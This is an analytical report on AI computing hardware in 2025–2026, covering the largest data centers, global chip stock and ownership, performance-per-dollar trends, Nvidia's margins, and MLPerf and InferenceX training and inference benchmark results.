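Figures for these sites need dates because they can change within weeks. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents that month, and by the end of the month both figures were about a third higher. Prometheus was the largest site in the June analysis but was not in the top five on the November list with the lower Colossus 2 figures. Such changes can come from newly installed chips or from better estimates of what was already there.

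The revised figure for Colossus 2 fits the faster growth trend, while the earlier figure was closer to the slower one. Extending the June trend line to the end of November gives about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, very close to the latest figure. With the earlier figure, the record would have been nearly a quarter below the line. Growth from Colossus in March 2025 at the slower, 2.5-fold rate would have brought the largest site to about one million.

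The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. In its September analysis, Epoch AI noted that the three record-breaking sites due in 2028 would have only about half the power that the trend implies. It treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend is based on few sites and the estimates of power and opening dates are uncertain.

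Announced data centers are a much poorer guide to future capacity than those under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, that only half of those will reach their planned capacity, and therefore that owners will use 25% of the announced power. This calculation omits the power used by sites that fall short of their planned capacity, so the share could be somewhat higher even if both assumptions are right.

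The largest data center may not be the largest training cluster, because its owner can divide it among several customers or use much of it to run finished models, and a developer can connect several sites for one training run.

### The worldwide stock

Chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its first count, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

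*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average about 3.3-fold a year, so the estimates are consistent. The lower one is the better guide to current growth because it leaves out the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant change, and some buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. It is a coincidence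 that the largest data center has also grown 3.3-fold a year, since that figure describes a single site over a different period.

At the lower rate, the stock would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. This projection starts from sales of roughly 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. The stock would be about 2.5 times as large as a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November. If the projection is right, Colossus 2 holds less than 4% of the world's AI computing capacity.

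### More spending and better chips

A site's computing capacity can grow because of a larger budget or because chips do more per dollar, and comparing the trends in power and computing helps separate the two. Epoch AI found that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so it estimates every site's cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networks, and the rest for buildings, land and utilities. If the cost per watt stays the same, a site's power grows as fast as the money spent on it.

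The record site's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, while its power, and so roughly its cost, grew 2.3-fold. Better chips account for the remaining factor of 1.43 a year. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied growth factors into sums, about 70% of the growth came from spending and 30% from better chips.

The data from Pilz and colleagues show the same split. Cost rose 1.9-fold a year and performance 2.5-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold. The newer chips were faster but also cost more and used more power, so better chips contributed less than the half of the growth that the figures for chip numbers and speed might suggest. Epoch AI's rate for servers and networks gives a cost of about $7 billion for Colossus in early 2025, the same as the estimate by Pilz and colleagues.

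The split is approximate, because the 90% interval for power growth implies a yearly gain from chips of between 22% and 74%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which is close to the central estimate.

At the combined rate, the largest site becomes ten times as powerful in just under two years, compared with more than six years with better chips alone. Large budgets have therefore brought today's largest systems forward by years, but budgets cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

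### Owners and users

Those five companies, often called hyperscalers, are the largest owners of cloud and data center capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. These figures do not show who uses the chips, because Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company.

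Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out large amounts of AI chip capacity. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google and Meta use chips in their own AI laboratories and to run the systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025. The last column compares the central estimates with an operating stock of 16 million H100-equivalents.

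| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have wide uncertainty intervals because neither parent company says how much of its capacity goes to its AI laboratory. It is unclear from the estimates whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more chips.

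Together, the five developers used about 38% of the operating stock, or roughly half if chips take six months to install. Newcomers cannot simply use the rest, because much of it runs recommendation systems, and other developers and cloud customers use it for language models, images, video, biology and robotics.

Because AI chips can be rented, more companies have access to them than own them. Anthropic built up more than a million H100-equivalents without owning data centers on that scale, and a small company can rent just a few chips. But renters depend on a few suppliers, some of which compete with them. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. SpaceXAI built Colossus for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of the first site and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

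Use may soon become more concentrated too. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if their combined capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in about three years. Either outcome would require the two companies to keep up their current pace of expansion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

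## Chip specifications and purchase prices

Better chips account for about 30% of the recent growth of the largest AI data centers, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Chip specifications and prices are a more direct measure of the improvement in chips, and usable records go back to 2006. Researchers' estimates of the annual increase in speed per dollar range from 26% to 49%. At the lower rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows tenfold in about ten years, and at the higher rate in less than six. The estimates differ mostly because researchers chose different chips, numerical precision and prices.

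### How researchers fit the trend

Researchers start with a list of chips and divide each chip's peak speed by its price, usually adjusted for inflation. They then assume steady exponential growth:

speed per dollar = *a* × e^(*bt*)

Here *t* is the year of release, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the rate of growth. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope *b*, and a regression finds the line closest to the data points. The yearly growth is e^*b* − 1 and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ *b* years. For example, if *b* is 0.40, growth is 49% a year and the doubling time is 1.7 years.

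An ordinary regression counts every chip model once, so a card that hardly anyone bought affects the result as much as the H100. Prices are also hard to find, because large customers negotiate in bulk and Nvidia usually publishes no retail price for its best data center chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) leaves about a third of its chips out of the price analysis for lack of reliable figures.

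The choice of precision can reverse a ranking of chips by speed per dollar. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the most 32-bit speed per dollar of any chip in the data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, another consumer card, did about ten times as many operations per dollar at 4 bits.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Epoch AI combined two older datasets into one covering 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar in 32-bit calculations doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs in the dataset that AI researchers had used to train well-known models, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference was within statistical error, and Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs as they spent more, which would make the trend look faster even if hardware were improving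 no faster. The best-value GPUs of each month improved more slowly, with speed per dollar doubling every 2.95 years. Earlier researchers' estimates, mostly based on less data, ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

The 2023 study covered 47 accelerators common in AI research. For the 33 with usable prices, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Where a chip had no clear sale price, as with Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated one from the rental price, assuming that the cloud company kept 40% as profit.

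*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) covers leading data center chips. In Epoch AI's series, each GPU's price includes an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, so it is closer to what a data center pays than the price of a bare chip is.

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT limited their data to 102 Nvidia data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance per dollar grew 41% a year at 16-bit precision and 31% at 32-bit. They did not adjust prices for inflation; doing so would probably add three or four percentage points to each rate.

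In 2026 Epoch AI took a different approach and weighted each chip by its sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it calculated:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Performance per dollar grew at a trend rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later.

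| Study | Chips | Measure of speed | Growth in speed per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% |
| | 26 GPUs common in AI research | 32-bit | 40% |
| | Best-value GPUs of each month | 32-bit | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI accelerators | 32-bit | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data center chips | 16-bit and 32-bit | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data center GPUs | 32-bit | 31% |
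| | Nvidia data center GPUs | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, weighted by sales | Operations × bits | 49% |

### Why the rates differ

The sales-weighted figure describes what the average dollar bought, which can change even when no chip improves. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending from mid-2024 to early 2025 and almost none by the third quarter of 2025. Without it, average performance per dollar in early 2025 would have been about 9% higher, so part of the later rise came from the drop in H20 sales.

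The series is also short, with twelve quarterly points covering little more than one change of chip generation. A line through only the first and last points would rise by about 40% a year, not 49%. A forecaster who extends the 49% for a decade assumes that the next few generations will arrive as quickly as Blackwell did and improve as much on their predecessors.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit estimate is higher than Rahman's. They studied only Nvidia's data center GPUs, while Epoch AI's data included many less common chips. They also treated ordinary cores and tensor cores as one series, while Epoch AI analyzed them separately. If tensor cores made chips eight times as fast in a single generation, a single trend line would spread that jump over the whole period, while separate lines would leave it out. Over the 18 years of the MIT data, the jump would add about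 12% a year, which is enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

The single line is the better record of what buyers gained. It is the better basis for a forecast only if chip designers find another improvement as large as the tensor core. In that case, about 40% a year is reasonable, and a tenfold gain would take under seven years. Otherwise, 30% is closer, and a tenfold gain would take nearly nine years.

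### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, is a B300 GPU sold with a general-purpose processor. Epoch AI estimates that it costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, did after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

The 200-fold rise in performance is adjusted for precision. The P100 does 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, its lowest precision. The figure matches the GB300's 4-bit mode, with each 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Without that adjustment, operations per second rose about 800-fold. With both chips at 16 bits, the B300 specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected imply a rise of about 120-fold.

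| Measure | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations, each chip at its lowest precision | 800× | 145× | 74% |
| Operations × bits | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| 16-bit operations only | 120× | 22× | 41% |

The right row to use depends on the workload. If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, each 4-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one, and the raw operation count is a fair measure. If the model needs 16 bits, the faster, lower-precision modes don't help. Multiplying the operation count by the number of bits is a compromise between these cases.

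Differences in numerical precision also affect other chip comparisons. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar. The 17-fold figure matches a comparison of the H100's speed at 8-bit precision with the P100's at 16-bit precision. With both chips at 16-bit precision, the gain is about ninefold.

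Blackwell's advantage also depends partly on 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar by Epoch AI's measure, but only about 1.5 times for a buyer who cannot use fewer than 8 bits.

Nvidia's version of the trend, which admirers call Huang's law after Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang, mixes precisions more freely. In 2024 the company advertised a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the B200. The B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications. Without that assumption the gain is half as large, and using 16-bit numbers divides it by another four. The remaining gain of about 130-fold, or 84% a year, is still large, but it doesn't account for the B200's higher price.

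### Where the gains came from

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as manufacturers learn to make each one smaller. More transistors allow more arithmetic units on the same area of silicon. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AI accelerators fell behind this pace, with transistor counts doubling every 2.9 years. Their 32-bit speed grew faster, doubling every 2.3 years, so designers must also have been getting more arithmetic out of each transistor.

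Matrix units were the biggest step. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia's first tensor core, in 2017, did 64 of each per cycle, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third. One instruction covers all this work, and the circuit uses each number several times after fetching it. On average, accelerators with tensor cores are about eight times as fast on those cores at 16 bits as on ordinary cores at 32 bits. At the historical rate of improvement, a gain that large would have taken about seven years.

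Lower-precision number formats account for part of that eightfold gain and for further gains since. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and the usual formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now sometimes 4. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lowering precision are used up, because formats can't go much below 4 bits.

Chipmakers have also made the chips larger. The machines that print circuits can expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time, so Nvidia builds the B200 from two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimeters each and joins them with a fast link. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so Nvidia includes spare cores, as LineShine's processor does. The H100's silicon has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but customers get at most 16,896 of them. A larger package makes each chip faster, but it costs more and uses more power,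 so it improves speed per dollar much less than speed per chip.

These sources roughly account for the 120-fold gain in 16-bit speed from the P100 to the GB300. Transistor counts usually grow almost ninefold in nine years, and the second piece of silicon doubles that. The remaining factor of about seven probably comes mainly from matrix units. This division is rough because changes in clock speed and chip layout also contributed.

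Faster memory and links let a chip spend more of its time calculating, but they do not raise its peak speed, so a chart of peak speed per dollar leaves them out. Nvidia first used high-bandwidth memory in the P100, which could read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as any earlier Nvidia data center GPU. The standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server sped up only fourfold from 2011 to 2023, which is why Nvidia and Google built their own links between chips.

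### Slower progress in memory

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found these yearly growth rates across Nvidia's data center GPUs:

| | Per chip | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 41% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

After ten years at these rates, a dollar buys about 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only twice as much memory bandwidth. Inference with few users depends mainly on bandwidth, so the popular price-performance figures greatly overstate how fast hardware is getting cheaper for that use.

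Lower precision helps here too, because a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter of the memory and reading time of a 16-bit one. Links between chips also help, since a model spread over many chips can use the bandwidth of all of them. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Peak arithmetic speed can therefore also understate progress, at least for the large linked systems that AI companies now buy.

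### Energy efficiency

The energy efficiency of leading chips at 16 bits improves by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). As with price-performance, the estimate depends on precision. Epoch AI's 2023 study found a gain of 26% a year at 32 bits without tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gain of 55% a year for Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year at 16 bits, with tensor cores included.

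The energy efficiency of recent chips has improved less at a fixed precision. The B300 draws 1,100 watts and does about 45% more 16-bit operations per watt than the H100, which came out three years earlier, a gain of 13% a year. Adjusted for precision and including the 4-bit mode, the gain is about 31% a year. The B300 is an extreme case, because Nvidia designed it around 4-bit arithmetic. The B200 does better at 16 bits, with about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Neither chip matches the long-run trend at 16 bits, though both have improved faster than the recent leaders of the Green500.

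### Nvidia's margin and in-house chips

The price of a chip depends on its maker's profit as well as its technology. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the chip's production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The high-bandwidth memory costs about $2,900. Joining the parts into one package costs $1,100, and packages that fail testing add about $1,000, since Nvidia cannot recover the parts inside them. The two pieces of silicon that do the calculations cost only $900. Boards, power parts and assembly make up the rest.

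The implied gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%. Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves out research, software and everything outside the chip module. Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the servers and racks in which it sells most Blackwell chips. Its company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expects 71% to 72% for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

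Epoch AI estimates that the components in all the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost roughly $53 billion in 2025. According to its sales data, which also include two Chinese makers, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year. Components were thus a little over a quarter of what buyers paid.

Google and Amazon avoid most of this markup by designing their own chips and paying a manufacturing partner to make them. Their chips look much cheaper as a result:

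| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | Procurement cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | Procurement cost |

The ranking changes if Nvidia's chips are also valued at cost. The GB200 uses the B200 GPU, and without an 80% margin it would score nearly 9, well above the TPU v6e. The comparison favors Nvidia somewhat, because Google's cost includes its partner's profit. Still, it suggests that Google's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from a better chip.

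Google has that advantage because it can train and run its models on cheaper hardware than a competitor that buys from Nvidia. Customers who rent TPUs may not benefit, since Google sets the rental price. A shift toward in-house chips would also raise the sales-weighted average, even without technical progress. This effect has been small so far because Nvidia received most of the spending through 2025, but it may grow in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the previous quarter.

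Nvidia's margin also means that prices could fall a long way without better chips. Selling at production cost would cut the price of a B200 about fivefold, equal to four years of progress at 49% a year. Nvidia could not sell at cost and still pay for research and software, but strong competition could push prices part of the way down. Extrapolating from past prices would not predict such a fall, or a rise in memory prices.

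### What makers promise for current chips

Some caution is warranted with chipmakers' figures for their newest products. Nvidia's peak speeds assume a boosted clock rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip can hold this rate only for a limited time before it overheats.

According to AMD's 2025 specifications, the MI355X is 12% faster than Nvidia's B300 at 16 bits and has slightly more memory, but it uses 27% more power. In 2017, Nvidia's best chip was five times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits. According to Google's specifications, the TPU v7 is about as fast as the B300 at 8 bits. The high score of Amazon's Trainium2 in the table depends on Amazon's own speed figures as well as the chip's low procurement cost.

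Nvidia's latest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs that the company calls its most advanced platform yet. By November 2026, it was shipping to cloud companies including Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia advertised that the previous generation, Blackwell, had a cost per token up to ten times lower than Hopper's (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models*). Peak performance per dollar only roughly doubled between Hopper and Blackwell, so most of a tenfold saving would have to come from memory, links between GPUs, software and the choice of example.

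## Timed tests on AI workloads

A timed test measures how long different machines take to finish the same AI task. The model, data and required quality stay fixed, while the hardware and software vary. The result reflects factors that a specification sheet leaves out, such as how well the software uses the chip and how long chips wait for one another. Timed tests can check claims like Nvidia's that cost per token fell tenfold between two hardware generations whose peak speed per dollar only doubled.

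### Who runs the tests

MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members, publishes the best-known tests, called MLPerf. Chipmakers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that because training starts from random choices, submitters repeat each run, drop the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. Results still vary by about 5%, so smaller differences mean little. Submitters in the "closed" division must all use the same model, while those in the "open" division may change it.

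MLPerf Inference measures how many tokens per second a system gets from a trained model. According to StorageReview, the offline scenario makes all the requests available at once and lets the system group them in any way, while the server scenario sends requests at random times and requires the system to keep delays below a limit. Some models also have an interactive scenario with a stricter limit. Closed entries must stay close to the accuracy of a reference version, so entrants can't win by storing numbers in so few bits that accuracy drops too far.

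Submitters review one another's entries, and some publish instructions for reproducing their own, as AMD did in *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026). Nine of AMD's partners entered the same round, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that their scores were within 4% of AMD's. The partners' scores are a useful check on AMD's, although most of these partners sell its chips.

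SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a separate inference test, first called InferenceMAX and now InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests on hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. SemiAnalysis does the testing itself, but acknowledges that Nvidia provided hardware and that Nvidia engineers helped optimize the set-ups. In August 2026 the firm added AgentX, a test of long agent sessions (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). It replays recorded sessions and measures speed and cost, but not whether the agent completed its task.

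### Why peak speed misleads

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it can read all the parameters about 48 times a second. Because it must read them all to generate each token, a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

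Batching many users raises the total, but the chip must also read each conversation's working memory for every token. The table below shows the result for a server with eight H100s, which together hold 640 gigabytes and read 26.8 terabytes per second. It assumes 1 gigabyte of working memory per conversation and $2 per chip-hour, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Users at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
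|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 377 | $11.77 |
| 10 | 335 | 3,350 | $1.33 |
| 100 | 158 | 15,800 | $0.28 |
| 500 | 47 | 23,500 | $0.19 |

These are upper limits on speed, because the calculation leaves out the links between chips and the time needed to read each user's prompt. Adding the first few users barely slows replies. Going from 100 users to 500 cuts the cost by only a third and makes each reply take more than three times as long, because by then the chips spend most of their time reading conversations, and each user's conversation has to be read separately.

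CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that in July 2026 it ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on 68 of Nvidia's GB200 chips with 16,384 requests at once. Each chip produced 6,496 tokens a second, but each request received only about 27. Cloud companies can also sell faster replies at a higher price. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) points out that such "fast modes" need no special hardware, only smaller batches of requests.

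### Linking chips in a rack

Linking the eight chips in the example could more than quadruple their output. If each chip held its own copy of the model, it would have 10 gigabytes of memory left, enough for ten conversations, and the eight would produce about 3,350 tokens a second for 80 users. When linked, they store and read one copy between them and could produce about 14,300 tokens a second for the same 80 users.

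Sharing a model this way depends on fast links. In Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, each GPU's links carry 3.6 terabytes per second, four times as much as an H100's.

Racks matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. The mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would not fit on eight H100s even at 8 bits per parameter. With few users, a chip may read a whole expert to process a single token. In a rack, each chip can hold a few experts and receive all users' tokens for them, so it processes more tokens each time it reads an expert. NVIDIA reports that in a test of coding agents, a GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, and credits part of the gain to the link between the rack's 72 GPUs.

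A bigger group of linked GPUs is not always better. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the 72-GPU racks built from the same generation of chips.

### Training results in 2026

MLCommons published its latest training round, v6.1, on November 16, 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared its two newest generations on all seven tests, using equal numbers of chips:

| Task | Model | Chips | Vera Rubin's speed (GB300 = 1) |
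|---|---|---|---|
| Language model pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Language model pretraining | gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Language model pretraining | Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | 72 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5 397B | 64 | 1.4 |
| Image generation | FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Recommendation | DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4 |

Nvidia advertises "up to 2x", but the average gain is about 1.6-fold. The two generations came out roughly a year apart, so this is close to the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for peak 16-bit speed per chip. In this case, the specifications were a fair guide to training speed. MLPerf doesn't report prices, and a buyer who paid 1.6 times as much for a Vera Rubin chip would get no more training per dollar.

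In the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 Vera Rubin chips finished in 4.14 minutes, and the same number of GB300s finished in 8.03 minutes. These runs cover only a tiny part of the computation needed to create such a model. The faster run used 71 chip-hours, while creating Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours.

In the same round, going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin chips cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four. Koparkar (2026) gives this as 97% efficiency in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Much larger clusters scale less efficiently. In the June round, 8,192 chips of the Blackwell generation finished in 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA, which is only four times the speed of the 8.03-minute run with eight times as many chips. Newer software may have helped the smaller cluster, so the true loss of efficiency could be less than half.

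Other chipmakers enter fewer of the tests than Nvidia. In 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reported that AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning, which put AMD about one generation behind. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reported that Google also took part in the November 2026 round and kept pace with Nvidia.

### Inference results, with energy and cost

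AMD has been closer to Nvidia at inference. In MLPerf Inference v6.0 (April 2026), a server with AMD's MI355X chips ran Llama 2 70B at 92% of the speed of Nvidia's B300 in the offline scenario, 93% in the server scenario and 104% in the interactive one, according to StorageReview. The MI355X's rated 16-bit speed is 12% higher than the B300's, so AMD lost most or all of that advantage in the test. The MI355X was also 3.1 times as fast as AMD's previous generation, the MI325X, in the server scenario. Some of that gain came from moving the model to 4-bit numbers. Because the entry still had to meet the benchmark's accuracy requirement, the result suggests 4-bit arithmetic can be useful for real models.

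In the September round, v6.1, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips had the highest DeepSeek-R1 scores, while Nvidia's largest systems had 288 chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). AMD used 1.8 times as many chips, so its higher total speed doesn't show that each chip was faster. Nvidia's Vera Rubin was 95% faster than its GB300 in that round.

A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, measures systems at many different numbers of users and can also report power. Koparkar compares two systems running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on agent tasks. Each had to deliver at least 50 tokens a second to every user:

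| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Time within which 90% of replies began | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power | 60 kilowatts | 101 kilowatts |
| Energy per token | 27 joules | 2.4 joules |

At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 53 cents on the GB300 system and 5 cents on Vera Rubin. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result when Nvidia published it.

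The elevenfold gain in energy per token is much larger than the twofold gain in the September round, probably mostly because the two systems handled different numbers of requests at once. GB300 handled one request per chip, while Vera Rubin handled 32. The 50-token requirement seems to be near GB300's limit on this model, so GB300 could hardly batch requests. If users accepted slower replies, it could use larger batches and the gap would probably shrink considerably.

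Claims about cost need the same caution. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports, from InferenceX data, that GB300-generation systems cut the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with Hopper. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 has only 2.3 times the H100's peak performance per dollar. Both figures can be right, because the 35-fold saving applies at the response speed where the older chips do worst. Someone who needs fast replies from a large model may save that much, but someone processing documents overnight should expect to save far less.

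### Software gains on unchanged chips

Companies often enter the same chips in several rounds, and any improvement between those rounds must come from software. Nvidia's GB300 racks ran DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast in April 2026 as in September 2025, according to Smith's *Nvidia Claims MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with 288-GPU Blackwell Ultra Systems*. HardverFokusz.hu reports further software gains of up to 1.6-fold by September 2026. Nvidia chose which gains to highlight, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Still, seven months of software work sped up DeepSeek-R1 more than the next generation of chips did in the September round.

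These gains can distort comparisons between generations. If better software makes the old chip 2.7 times as fast after its launch, and the new chip launches with that software and is twice as fast again, the two launch results differ by more than fivefold, even though the new hardware contributes only a factor of two. Comparing both chips in the same round, as in the training table, avoids most of this problem.

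Early tests can also understate a new chip's performance because its software is immature. UncoverAlpha's *AI compute* cites SemiAnalysis measurements of GB200 racks, which began shipping in February 2025. In May the racks did no more training per dollar of total ownership cost than the H100, but by July they did 1.5 times as much.

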